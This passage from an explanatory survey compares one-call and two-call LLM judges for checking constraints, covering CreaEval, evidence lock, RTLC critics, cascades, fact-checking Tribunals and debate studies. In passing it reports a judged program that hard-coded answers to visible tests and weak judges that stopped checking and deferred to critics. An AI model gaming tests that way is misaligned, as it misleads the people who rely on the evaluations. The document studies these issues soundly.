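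In both papers, the second call receives the whole history and only has to name the answer. Later designs gave the second call a separate task. In *Verdict* (2025), a library from the company Haize Labs for building judges out of several calls, a second unit can verify the rationale of the first. According to the paper, judges built this way beat simple ones at moderating unsafe content, checking correctness and detecting made-up claims, but they did not beat OpenAI's o1 models on JudgeBench. Those models already reason at length before they answer, so this result suggests that longer reasoning in one call can provide some of the same benefit.

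### What the ruling call reads

Write c for the constraint, t for the task, y for the output, a for the analysis and v for the verdict. Two-call judging is then

a = R(c, t, y)

v = J(S), where S is a subset of {c, t, y, a}

R and J each stand for a model and its instructions. S has to include the analysis, because a ruling call without it would be an ordinary single-call judge.

Suppose that R and J are the same model, that S contains all four items and that the instructions don't change. A single call produces a given analysis and verdict with probability

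P(a, v | c, t, y) = P(a | c, t, y) × P(v | c, t, y, a)

A judge that reasons in one call and rules in a second produces any given reasoning and verdict with the same probability as a judge that does both in one call, because the model generates the verdict from the same preceding text in either case. The markers between requests make a small difference, but there is no reason to expect them to improve the judge.

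So a real difference between one call and two has to come from something the designer changes. The designer can leave the kettle reply out of the ruling call, which prevents its friendly tone from influencing the verdict. The designer can also give the ruling call new instructions, such as to look for mistakes in the analysis, or provide it with several analyses sampled independently from the reasoning call. Another option is to use a different model for the ruling, since it might not miss the same problems as the first.

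Models with built-in reasoning generate hidden reasoning text before their visible reply. Programs usually pass on only the visible reply, so the ruling call doesn't receive all of the reasoning, even when the designer intends it to. A model asked for analysis without a verdict can also still reach one in its hidden reasoning. Singh (2026) makes a related point in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*: a model may have reached its verdict before the explanation, even if the verdict is printed after it.

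The designs in use differ mainly in what they give the ruling call:

| The ruling call reads | What it can add | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only to name the label | A clean label from free text | Any mistake in the analysis |
| The constraint, the output and the analysis | A check of the analysis against the output | Misreadings that it shares with the reasoning call |
| The constraint and structured evidence, without the output | A verdict that the output's length and tone can't sway directly | Anything the evidence leaves out |
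| The question and several candidate verdicts with their reasoning | A comparison of competing arguments | A mistake that all candidates make |

Here is the variant with the analysis and the output, applied to the rule on legal advice. The reasoning call could get this prompt:

> A customer told a shop that her new kettle arrived cracked. Below is the reply that the shop's assistant wrote. One of the shop's rules for replies is: "Give no legal advice." Quote every passage that bears on this rule. For each passage, give the best reason to think that it breaks the rule and the best reason to think that it doesn't. Do not decide whether the reply follows the rule.
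>
> Reply: [the full text of the reply]

A good analysis would quote the sentence on consumer law and set out both readings of it, as advice on her rights and as a mere reason for the refund. The ruling call then gets this prompt:

> Below are a rule for a shop's replies, one reply, and notes on that reply by another reader. Check first that the notes quote the reply correctly and leave out nothing that matters. Then decide whether the reply follows the rule. Answer with one label: met, partly met or not met.
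>
> Rule: Give no legal advice.
>
> Reply: [the full text of the reply]
>
> Notes: [the analysis from the reasoning call]

The first prompt forbids a verdict because the model might otherwise just adopt it in the ruling call. The evidence-only variant omits the reply and the instruction to check the notes from the second prompt.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "upstream lock-in" for the risk of relying on faulty notes. When each stage depends on the one before, people can trace how a verdict came about, but a bad extraction limits every later judgement. The survey covers judges that carry out their own checks. To qualify, a judge must have at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or reassesses a judgement in light of another check's findings, and a later assessment must use the result. Reasoning inside one call does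 not qualify, nor does a vote among independent overall scores, even if each scorer has a different persona. Critique followed by reassessment does qualify, as do verifiers that each test a different claim before their results are combined.

By this standard, a ruling call that only names the label probably isn't a separate check, because it tests nothing. The ruling call in the kettle example does count as one, since it has to compare the notes with the reply. The standard describes only the procedure, so a design can meet it without being more accurate than a single call.

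### CreaEval and the ruling model that never sees the response

The largest reported gain from splitting the call in two comes from a system for scoring creativity. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, built CreaEval for a test in which a language model works through a future scenario, such as microplastics threatening the seas around Hawaii in 2035. The model lists up to eight challenges, picks one, proposes up to eight solutions, writes five criteria, ranks the solutions by them and develops the top-ranked one into an action plan. Two people scored 200 of these six-step responses on 20 dimensions, such as originality and relevance, each with a maximum of between 5 and 16 points. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.84.

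CreaEval's reasoning model reads the response one step at a time. For each step it gets the scenario, the text of that step, a description of the dimensions and a memory of the earlier steps:

(e_t, m_t) = f(scenario, response_t, dimensions_t, M_{t−1})

Here e_t is the evidence for step t, arranged by dimension, m_t is a summary of that step, and M_{t−1} collects the summaries so far. The model needs this memory because a solution in step three, for instance, only makes sense given the problem chosen in step two. The model is instructed to use only what the text contains and to leave a dimension empty if there is no evidence for it. After six such calls, a ruling model reads the scenario, all the evidence and the scoring rules, but not the response itself, and gives every score in one pass.

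Four different models took turns as the ruling model. Average agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa with squared distances, was:

| Method | Weighted kappa | Median tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring in one call | 0.24 | 13,000 |
| Written reasoning, one call per step | 0.22 | 66,000 |
| Structured notes and scores in one call | 0.21 | 16,000 |
| Small model trained on human scores | 0.47 | not reported |
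| CreaEval | 0.64 | 43,000 |

CreaEval makes seven calls and uses more than three times as many tokens as direct scoring, so the two aren't compared at equal compute. Extra tokens alone can't explain the gain, because step-by-step reasoning used even more and did slightly worse than direct scoring. But nobody tested, for example, averaging several rounds of direct scoring that together used as many tokens as CreaEval.

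It is less clear that the split deserves the credit. The version with structured notes in one call differs from CreaEval in more than the missing second call. Judging by its token count, it also handles all six steps at once. The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system at a time, help to separate the two changes:

| | All six steps at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
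| Same call analyses and scores | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Separate ruling call | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The cells are not perfectly comparable because the 0.22 comes from free reasoning without CreaEval's structured notes. Still, adding only a separate ruling call made the results much worse. When the reasoning model had to extract evidence for all six steps at once, it sometimes wrote just "Yes" or "No" for a dimension, and the ruling model did not have the response to check. This is an extreme case of upstream lock-in. Memory also mattered, since kappa fell to 0.49 without it. The study doesn't include a version that takes structured notes step by step, with memory, and scores in the same call, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the split.

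Results on two simpler tests support the split more clearly, because these tests have no steps to separate. CreaEval reached 0.74 on the originality of unusual uses for an everyday object and 0.71 on short stories, compared with 0.27 and 0.36 for direct scoring. However, the researchers don't report results for structured notes in one call on either test, so the notes themselves may account for part of the gain.

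Of the 20 dimensions, the closest to constraint checking is whether the response filled in its ranking table correctly. The rules for the table are definite, and a short program could probably check most of them. CreaEval's kappa on this dimension was 0.94, compared with 0.46 for direct scoring and 0.37 for taking notes and scoring in one call. In one example, both note-taking methods found four errors in the table, but the single call still gave 5 out of 5, while CreaEval's ruling model gave 1. The single call failed in the way Xu describes, where the judge finds the fault but doesn't act on it. This is only one example, but the gap on the whole dimension suggests that such failures weren't rare.

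Most of the judging is already done in the notes that the ruling model receives. In one case, the notes on whether the chosen problem matters enough call it "a minor issue" of "low importance", and the ruling model turns that into 6 out of 10. The judgments in the notes also explain why the four ruling models agreed so closely. In step one, the notes assign a category to each challenge, so the ruling model only has to count the categories, and all four models gave identical scores. This agreement shows that the notes are clear. Kappa stayed above 0.6 whichever of the four models wrote the notes, which is better evidence that they are also accurate. A small model reached 0.63 when trained on the notes and 0.47 when trained on the raw responses.

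Part of CreaEval's advantage is specific to long scales. Judges that score directly tend to crowd their scores near the top. On how fully the action plan is developed, direct scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores but a weighted kappa of only 0.17. Consistent generosity lowers weighted kappa but not correlation, so direct scoring put the plans in a moderately good order but used the wrong part of the scale. CreaEval raised the correlation to 0.71 and, by a larger margin, kappa to 0.51. A generous judge choosing between met, partly met and not met could still answer "met" too often, but with only three verdicts there is much less room for this kind of error.

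### When notes replace the answers

Singh tested the evidence-only design on 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets with human preferences and got the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with reasoning on, each judged every pair in both orders under four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgements.

In the standard procedure, the judge reads both answers, explains its reasoning and picks one. In the structured version, it must also list criteria and exact evidence in the same call. In *evidence lock*, one call lists strengths, errors and evidence without naming a winner, and a second call picks the winner from that list alone. *Pointwise lock* uses a separate call to assess each answer and a third to compare the two assessments.

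| Procedure | Calls | Agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, GPT-5 | Output tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Evidence lock did worse than the standard procedure for both judges on all three datasets. Its verdicts were also less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on 19% of pairs under evidence lock and 11% under the standard procedure. Asking for evidence did no harm as long as the judge could still see the answers.

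The obvious explanation is that the notes lose details that the ruling call then can't recover. Singh considers this plausible but unproven, because evidence lock changes several things at once. It adds a call, separates the stages, fixes the notes and removes the answers. Singh recommends that the final judge read both the notes and the original answers, as in the kettle prompts above. This is sensible, but none of the four procedures here tests it.

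The conflict with CreaEval may have more to do with the type of judgement than with the length of the responses. CreaEval assigns points, and graded notes can help a model use the scale as people do. Choosing between two answers involves no scale, so notes have little to correct there and could make the judgement much worse. Length may also play a part, since good notes may help a judge find what matters in long, tangled six-step responses, whereas half the pairs in Singh's longest dataset had no more than about 3,100 characters for both answers together. But length doesn't explain why CreaEval also beat direct scoring on unusual uses for an object, which are typically short.

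Constraint checking partly resembles both tasks. As in CreaEval, the judge assesses a single text, but it picks from a few labels instead of awarding points. For the return-period constraint, the note "no passage states a return period" contains everything the ruling call needs, if it is correct. For the legal-advice constraint, the exact wording of the sentence on consumer law matters, and a paraphrase such as "mentions the customer's rights" could easily change the verdict. The reply is only 44 words long, so the shop seems to have little to gain by leaving it out of the ruling call.

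### RTLC and the critic with ten candidates

A ruling call can also read several attempts at the same judgement. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. RTLC stands for "Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique". The "research" stage is just a fixed prompt that tells the model to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in its explanation and simplify it before choosing an answer. Ten independent calls use this prompt at temperature 0.4, so they produce different reasoning and sometimes different verdicts. The same model then acts as the critic at temperature 0. It reads the original question and all ten candidates, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each, and gives the final verdict.

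| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain judge that returns only a letter | 64.6% |
| One call with self-critique before the verdict | 70.4% |
| One candidate with the teaching prompt | 74.0% |
| Majority vote over ten candidates | 77.7% |
| Critic that reads ten candidates | 78.6% |

The teaching prompt added 9.4 points of the 14-point gain and voting added another 3.7, so most of the gain didn't come from the critic. The prompt seems to have helped largely because the plain judge doesn't reason at all. Preliminary tests suggest that the prompt's required answer format alone added about 3 of the 9.4 points, which fits poorly with the idea that judges reason better without a required format.

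In theory, a critic has an advantage over a vote because it can choose a well-argued minority view. Suppose a reply gives the customer "two weeks to send it back" and seven of ten analyses report that it never mentions 14 days. A vote would fail the reply, but a critic could pass it because the other three analyses quote the passage and two weeks is 14 days.

In practice, the critic gained 0.9 points over the vote, or about three pairs out of 350. A repeat with three random seeds on 100 pairs gave 78.0% for the critic and 77.4% for the vote, a gap about as large as the variation between seeds. Morandi also reports that the two methods disagreed on 24 pairs and that the critic was right on 18 of them, which would put it 12 pairs ahead, or 3.4 points. The critic failed to return a readable verdict on about five pairs, which count as wrong, but these are too few to explain the discrepancy. One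 of the figures must be wrong, so the 18-to-6 split is poor evidence that critics recover correct answers that the majority voted against.

The paper's output-token figures have a similar problem. The paper reports that the full procedure uses 47 times as many output tokens as the plain judge, but its counts are about 6,500 for the full procedure and 5 for the plain judge, a ratio of about 1,300.

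The result for self-critique within one call is more favorable to the split. Asking the model to assess itself before answering gave 70.4%, below the 74.0% for a single candidate without that request. Morandi argues that this is because a model can't easily recover once it has committed to a wrong answer, whereas a separate critic can compare real alternatives. The two runs used different temperatures, which may account for some of the difference.

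Ten candidates from one model also tend to make the same errors. If each were right 74% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong on about one pair in 700,000. Yet in roughly half of the 75 pairs that the critic still got wrong, all ten had made the same mistake. In some of these pairs, one program contained hard-coded answers to the visible tests. In others, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. If a model tends to read "legal advice" narrowly, ten of its analyses will probably all pass the kettle reply, and neither a vote nor a critic using the same model is likely to reject it.

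### Sending on only the hard cases

A *cascade* also uses a second call, but only when the first one is unsure. If the first call costs C₁, the second costs C₂ and the share of cases sent on is p, the average cost is

C₁ + p × C₂

In two-call judging, p is always 1. A cascade also differs in that its second call usually has a stronger model judge the case without reading the first call's analysis. Subramanian's pairing of a decision model with Claude Opus 5.5 was a cascade of this kind. The two methods can be combined by having a cheap judge rule on clear cases and using a reasoning call and a ruling call only for the doubtful ones.

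How well this works then depends on the threshold for "unsure", which a developer can set using a sample of verdicts that people have also labelled. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that starts with a very high threshold, so that the judge decides only its most confident cases, and lowers it step by step. At each step, the developer counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, and stops before this limit exceeds the error rate they will tolerate. When the judge's confidence is below the threshold, the system abstains or passes the case on.

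Their paper deals with choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 replies. With that many options, confidence becomes a poor guide because the judge spreads its probability over all of them. They therefore have the judge pick a shortlist first, then apply the threshold to its choice from that shortlist. A constraint judge chooses among only three labels, so it probably doesn't need a shortlist.

The limit on the error rate requires a fair number of labels. Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of the verdicts it accepts without a second call are wrong. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the accepted part of the sample, that part must contain at least 59 verdicts, because a judge with a 5% error rate would get 58 in a row right slightly more than 5% of the time. If the judge makes one mistake, the shop needs at least 93 accepted verdicts. The calculation assumes that future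 replies resemble the sample, so a threshold set on complaints about kettles may not hold once the shop starts selling insurance.

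## Whether the second call is worth its cost

A second call can change a verdict from wrong to right (*repair*) or from right to wrong (*damage*). If the first call has correctly found that the kettle reply states no return period, the second call can only damage that verdict. The more accurate the first call is, the more of its verdicts the second call can only damage.

### The break-even condition

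Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right, d the share of right verdicts that the second step damages, and r the share of wrong verdicts that it repairs. Accuracy after the second step is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)r is greater than ad, which means that

r/d > a/(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the first verdict | r/d must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 |
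| 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

If a judge is right on 950 of 1,000 constraints and a second call corrects 30% of the 50 mistakes, the second call adds 15 correct verdicts. That gain disappears if the second call also changes about 1.6% of the 950 correct verdicts to wrong ones.

The condition can also be written as a < r/(r + d), so for known rates, a second step stops helping once accuracy reaches r/(r + d). But the rates will probably change with the judge. A good judge's remaining mistakes are harder to repair, though its correct verdicts may also be harder to overturn.

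Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but the shop may consider some mistakes worse than others. The judge in the first table of invented verdicts found 8 of the 10 broken constraints. If a second call finds the other two but wrongly fails four constraints that the replies had met, accuracy drops by two points. A shop that worries mostly about missed failures may still want that second call. The condition also works for one gold label at a time, with a as the judge's recall on that label.

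A second step adds (1 − a)r − ad right verdicts per constraint. In the earlier cost example, the ruling call added 700 units to a judgement that cost 1,925. If it raises accuracy by three percentage points, each additional right verdict costs 700/0.03, or about 23,300 units, which is about as much as twelve complete single-call judgements.

### Three hundred claims on the same evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, counted repairs and damages in fact-checking, where the judge labels each claim as supported, refuted, having conflicting evidence, or lacking enough information. They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence and verdicts from human annotators. For each claim, every procedure received the same passages, usually eight. Some were the annotators' notes on that claim, and the rest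 were notes on other claims. No procedure could search for more, so an extra call could add judgement but no new information.

The simplest procedure was a single call to Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. The second was a vote, in which the same model read the passages in five different orders and the majority verdict won. The third, which the researchers call a Tribunal, divides the work into roles:

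1. An advocate and a challenger each quote passages and state whether the quotations support or refute the claim.
2. Code discards any quotation that does not occur in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show, and decides what they establish.
4. Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposed one and the finding passes some further rules.
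5. Code derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

Hiding the proposed conclusion keeps the auditor from copying it. The researchers call a verdict that passes all these checks a certificate. They also tested a combination that uses the Tribunal's verdict when it issues a certificate and the single judge's verdict otherwise.

The results below are for the 9B model in every role. Repairs and damages are relative to the single judge, which was right on 186 claims and wrong on 114.

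| Procedure | Right | Repairs | Damages | r/d | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | | | | 3,754 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 17 | 7 | 4.0 | 18,678 |
| Judge with certificates substituted | 195 | 16 | 7 | 3.7 | about 21,000 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 22 | 44 | 0.8 | 17,244 |

The vote repaired 17 of 114 wrong verdicts, so r is 0.149, and damaged 7 of 186 right ones, so d is 0.038. The ratio r/d is about 4, well above the 1.6 needed to improve on a judge with 62% accuracy. The ratio is also above 1.6 when the certificates replace the judge's verdicts, but it is far below 1.6 for the Tribunal alone.

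Both successful procedures used a lot of tokens for what they achieved. Each additional correct verdict took about 450,000 extra tokens with the vote, enough for the single judge to check roughly 120 more claims, and 575,000 with the certificates, enough for roughly 150. The gains are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.3 to 6.7 points for the vote and 0 to 6 points for the certificates.

At these rates, the vote would stop helping a judge once its accuracy reached 80%, and the certificates would stop helping at 79%. Lee and colleagues tested constraint judges that were 78% to 86% accurate. With the same r and d, a vote would lower an 85% accurate judge's accuracy by about one point. These rates come from a small model on a different task, so they aren't a forecast for constraint judges, but they show that a gain for a weak fact-checker may not carry over to a fairly good constraint judge.

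The Tribunal alone did badly mainly because it abstained often. Of its 166 certificates, 78% were right, while the single judge was right in 75% of the cases where it committed to a verdict. But the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the judge was right on 63 of those. The researchers counted an abstention as "not enough information", which was the correct answer for only 45 of the 300 claims.

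Some abstentions came from the code. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet contained three figures between 8% and 11%. Three of the single judges refuted the claim. In one hearing, both proposers cited the figures and the auditor agreed, but a rule required a numerical comparison to cover a period named in the claim. The claim named no period, so the code rejected the finding. A team that derives its verdicts by code could have the same problem when a rule suits most replies but not the one being checked.

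### The call that interprets the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the Tribunal with six different assignments of models to roles. Used alone, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 claims. The outcome of a hearing depended mostly on the auditor's model. Two Tribunals with the same auditor agreed on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. Two with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. The worst single judge in the study, right on just 99 claims, did no visible harm as a challenger.

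In CreaEval, by contrast, the ruling model made little difference because the notes already contained most of the judgement. The two results are consistent if the call that interprets the evidence matters most. The Tribunal's proposers mostly select quotations, which the auditor has to interpret. Similarly, if the shop's reasoning call only copies out the sentence about consumer law, the ruling call determines whether that sentence is legal advice, but if the notes already describe it as "advice on the customer's rights", the reasoning call has largely made the decision.

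Using a larger model as the judge did not help. The 27B model from the same family was right on 156 claims as a single judge, 30 fewer than the 9B model, because it answered "not enough information" far more often. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage gave the crime and the sentences but not the names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while the 27B judge did not because the passage lacked evidence that these were the same men. The Tribunals split in the same way, according to their auditors.

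The 27B judge's reading was defensible, since its prompt required evidence for the whole claim. The researchers had developed that prompt with the 9B model and turned built-in reasoning off for every model. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse judges in general, but better evidence that a developer should try a model as a single judge on similar material before making it the auditor.

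A second model can correct a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Choosing a second model from another developer, as is usually advised, did not make the errors more independent here. The 27B Qwen judge and a Gemma judge of similar size were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. On a scale where 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 means that they fall on the same claims, this pair scored 0.78, while the two Qwen judges of different sizes scored 0.52.

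The largest gain came from pairing a hesitant judge with a more decisive auditor. Replacing verdicts of the 27B judge with certificates from a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor corrected 37 wrong verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy by ten points. This brought the number of correct verdicts to 186, the same as the 9B judge achieved alone in a single call.

### Comparing designs at the same cost

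Because a two-call judge costs more than a single call, it is fairer to compare it with other ways of spending the same money. The obvious alternative is to run the single-call judge several times and take the majority verdict. In the fact-checking study, voting did as well as the certificates and used slightly fewer tokens. In RTLC, voting accounted for nearly all of the critic's improvement over a single candidate.

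Results on other tasks mostly agree. Pavlíček and colleagues report that Choi, Zhu and Li attributed most of the gain from debates among several models to the majority vote over their first answers. Tran and Kiela compared one call with five multi-model designs under the same limit on reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, the single call was the best or statistically tied with the best, except when the context was heavily corrupted. Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting at equal computing time, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of these experiments tested judging constraints, and they don't show whether a narrower division of labour would do better.

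A cheaper second call asks the same model to review its own answer. Huang and colleagues, also cited in that review, found that without outside feedback, models change right answers to wrong ones at least as often as they correct wrong ones. By the break-even condition, such a step can't raise accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues let a 9B judge run one further search and then give a second verdict on each of 100 claims. This doubled the tokens but did not change whether any verdict was correct.

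According to the review, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction can work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This exception might matter for constraints. Confirming that a quoted sentence states a 14-day return period is easier than searching a long reply for one. But deciding whether the sentence on consumer law counts as advice is just as hard the second time.

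### Whether the second model checks or defers

Even if the first call finds something the second would have missed, the second still has to use it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how judges treat another model's objections. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, then acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees with that solution. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, and hidden tests or a known answer provide the gold label.

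Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, compared with a format in which only the proposer argues its case. It made no detectable difference for the other two pairs. In the three pairs that benefited, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds rarely changed a verdict.

A shorter format, in which the judge reads the solution and a single critique, is therefore both cheaper and closer to two-call judging. The table compares this format with one in which the judge sees only the solution. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program, before giving a correct verdict.

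| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Checked without critique | Checked with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +18.5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +17.7 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +14.0 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programs | −1.6 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programs | +2.3 | 61% | 25% |

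The two judges that gained nothing largely stopped checking once they had a critique to read. In one case, the critic correctly warned gpt-oss-20B that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge claimed in a table that the program has a special rule for 0, which it doesn't, and passed the program with 99% confidence. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, by contrast, checked a similar warning. It had accepted a faulty program without the critique, after going through the sample inputs and one trivial case. When given the critique, it worked through the critic's argument for itself and then constructed a new input on which the program failed.

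The researchers had Claude Opus sort the reasoning behind the verdicts into four kinds, which can overlap:

| Kind of reasoning | What the judge does | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own derivation, trace or test | 78–100% of right verdicts in the three pairs that gained; 16–53% in the other two when a critic took part |
| Shortcut | Repeats or relies on a claim without checking it | 92–100% of wrong approvals by the two judges that gained nothing |
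| Accepting the proposer's framing | Checks the solution against the proposer's own rule instead of the task | 89–100% of wrong approvals on puzzles; 9–51% on programs for the Qwen3.5-35B judge |
| Rationalisation | Builds a plausible argument for a wrong verdict | 67–100% of wrong rejections |

No person has checked a sample of these labels, so small differences mean little, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 67% to 16%. The last row suggests that more reasoning may not prevent damage, since judges that rejected correct solutions had usually reasoned at some length before doing so.

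Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that gained nothing, so five pairs can't show how much each condition matters.

If the first condition holds and the critic is the better judge, a developer with access to the critic could use its verdict and skip the second call. In the first pair, the critic's own agreements and disagreements work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.86, and the judge that read its critique scored 0.85. Two calls make more sense when the final judge has to be a weaker system or a person, which is the situation debate research addresses.

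The researchers also tried the strong Qwen model as the judge, which comes closer to splitting one judge into two calls. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.80 without a critique to 0.85 with one, but the gain may have come from the prompts. The same model scored 0.86 as a critic, with a prompt that put less emphasis on finding faults, so a single call with that prompt would apparently have done just as well.

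The experiments included one control for token use, in which two independent proposers argued for their own solutions, and it performed worse than debate. But the extra tokens went to more arguing and no additional judging, so it's unclear how a vote over several verdicts from the same judge would have compared with debate.

### How reasoning sways a judge

A critic can disagree, but the reasoning that reaches the second call often supports only one conclusion. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how such reasoning affects a judge. A model answered 500 factual questions and wrote out its reasoning. Other models then said whether they were sure each answer was correct, once after seeing only the answer and once after also seeing the reasoning. The setup with reasoning resembles a ruling call that reads an analysis with a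 conclusion, except that the reasoning comes from the model being judged.

The effect depended heavily on both the judge and the writer. In the table, "agreement" is the share of verdicts that match the truth.

| Writer of the reasoning | Judge | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% |
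| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 55.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use the reasoning to spot errors when a weak model wrote it, but was misled when a strong model did. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the wrong answers before it saw DeepSeek's reasoning and 87% afterwards. A better model in the reasoning call may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch in the ruling call.

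Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answer and the argument for it were unchanged. When the same sentences came at the end instead, the rate fell only to 39.2%. A ruling call might similarly reject a sound analysis of the kettle reply because the analysis opens with a digression.

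An important limitation is that the judges had to answer with a single word and could not reason about what they had read. A ruling call that first works through the analysis might resist it better, as the Qwen3.5-35B judge did with critiques, but it would also cost more.

The study also includes a small comparison in which three Qwen models judged their own answers to the questions, either in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call that included the reasoning. Agreement was 63.2%, 59.8% and 60.1% with one call, and 63.3%, 61.3% and 57.9% with two. These results would be expected if a second call to the same model, with all the same information, adds nothing.

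### What a second call can offer besides accuracy

People who favour a second step can reply that they are paying for evidence as well as accuracy. A Tribunal certificate includes quotations that a person can look up, while a majority vote produces only a count. If a customer disputes how the shop handled her complaint, the shop may need to show which sentence broke which rule.

But a record is useful only if it contains the actual reasons for the verdict. In an earlier run of the Tribunal, the researchers found the reasoning behind two of the three repairs unsound. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore don't count inspectability as a proven advantage over the vote. The shop can also get checked quotations from a single call.

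Abstention is another possible benefit of the second call. For legal advice, leaving doubtful replies to a person may matter more than a few points of accuracy. The fact-checking study tested abstention by removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages about other claims, so ideally no procedure would have reached a verdict on any claim.

| Procedure | Claims decided without the evidence |
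|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 (14%) |
| 27B judge | 21 (7%) |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 (13%) |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 25 (8%) |

Most of these verdicts were right, so some of the passages may have been relevant, or the models may have relied on memory. Other verdicts were clearly unfounded. For the claim that a year of vegan eating saves 365 animals, the packet included a note that an unrelated statement came from "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted the note accurately but wrongly treated it as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the code issued a certificate. The cautious 27B judge decided least often and needed only one call, so a developer who wants more abstentions can try a different judge or a stricter prompt before adding roles.

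A second call is easiest to justify when it has information or ability that the first call lacked. The debate study supports this, since the judges that gained most were those that received objections from a stronger model. The shop might give the ruling call its written policy on legal advice, or a list of past replies that its lawyer has ruled on, which could raise r without raising d. A single call could read the same material, so the second call has an advantage only when the material is too long or too expensive to include every time. The shop could then use a cascade that includes it only for doubtful replies.

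### What a fair test would compare

A fair test on constraints would give every design the same model, outputs, constraints, gold labels and instructions for interpreting each rule. Each design would also get the same token budget, counting hidden reasoning and the input that a second call rereads. The test should compare at least a single call with longer reasoning, a majority vote over several single calls, and a reasoning call followed by a ruling call that can see the output. Adding a version in which the ruling call sees only the reasoning call's notes would separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of hiding the output.

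The results should show, for each gold label, how many wrong verdicts the second call corrects and how many correct verdicts it makes wrong, because a second call that only marks more replies as failing will catch missed failures but also overturn correct passes. Repeated runs would show whether the second call makes verdicts more stable or adds variation.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. The smallest difference in accuracy that it can detect with 80% power is roughly

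2.8 × √(c/n)

where n is the number of constraints and c is the share on which exactly one of the two designs is right. In the fact-checking study, c was 8% for the vote against the single judge, so 300 claims could reveal a difference of about 4.6 points. The 653 constraints in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues would bring this down to about 3.1 points. Detecting a gain of one point would take about 6,300 constraints, or more if many belong to the same reply, because verdicts on one reply tend to be right or wrong together.

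It is unclear whether anyone has published a test like this for constraint checking. The fact-checking study has the closest method. It holds the evidence fixed, includes a vote at similar cost, and counts repairs and damages separately, but its second step involves several roles and its task is different. Until developers have such results for their own constraints, a few hundred labelled verdicts will give rough estimates of a, r and d, and a vote at the same cost is the baseline to compare the second call against.

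## Constraints that can be read in more than one way

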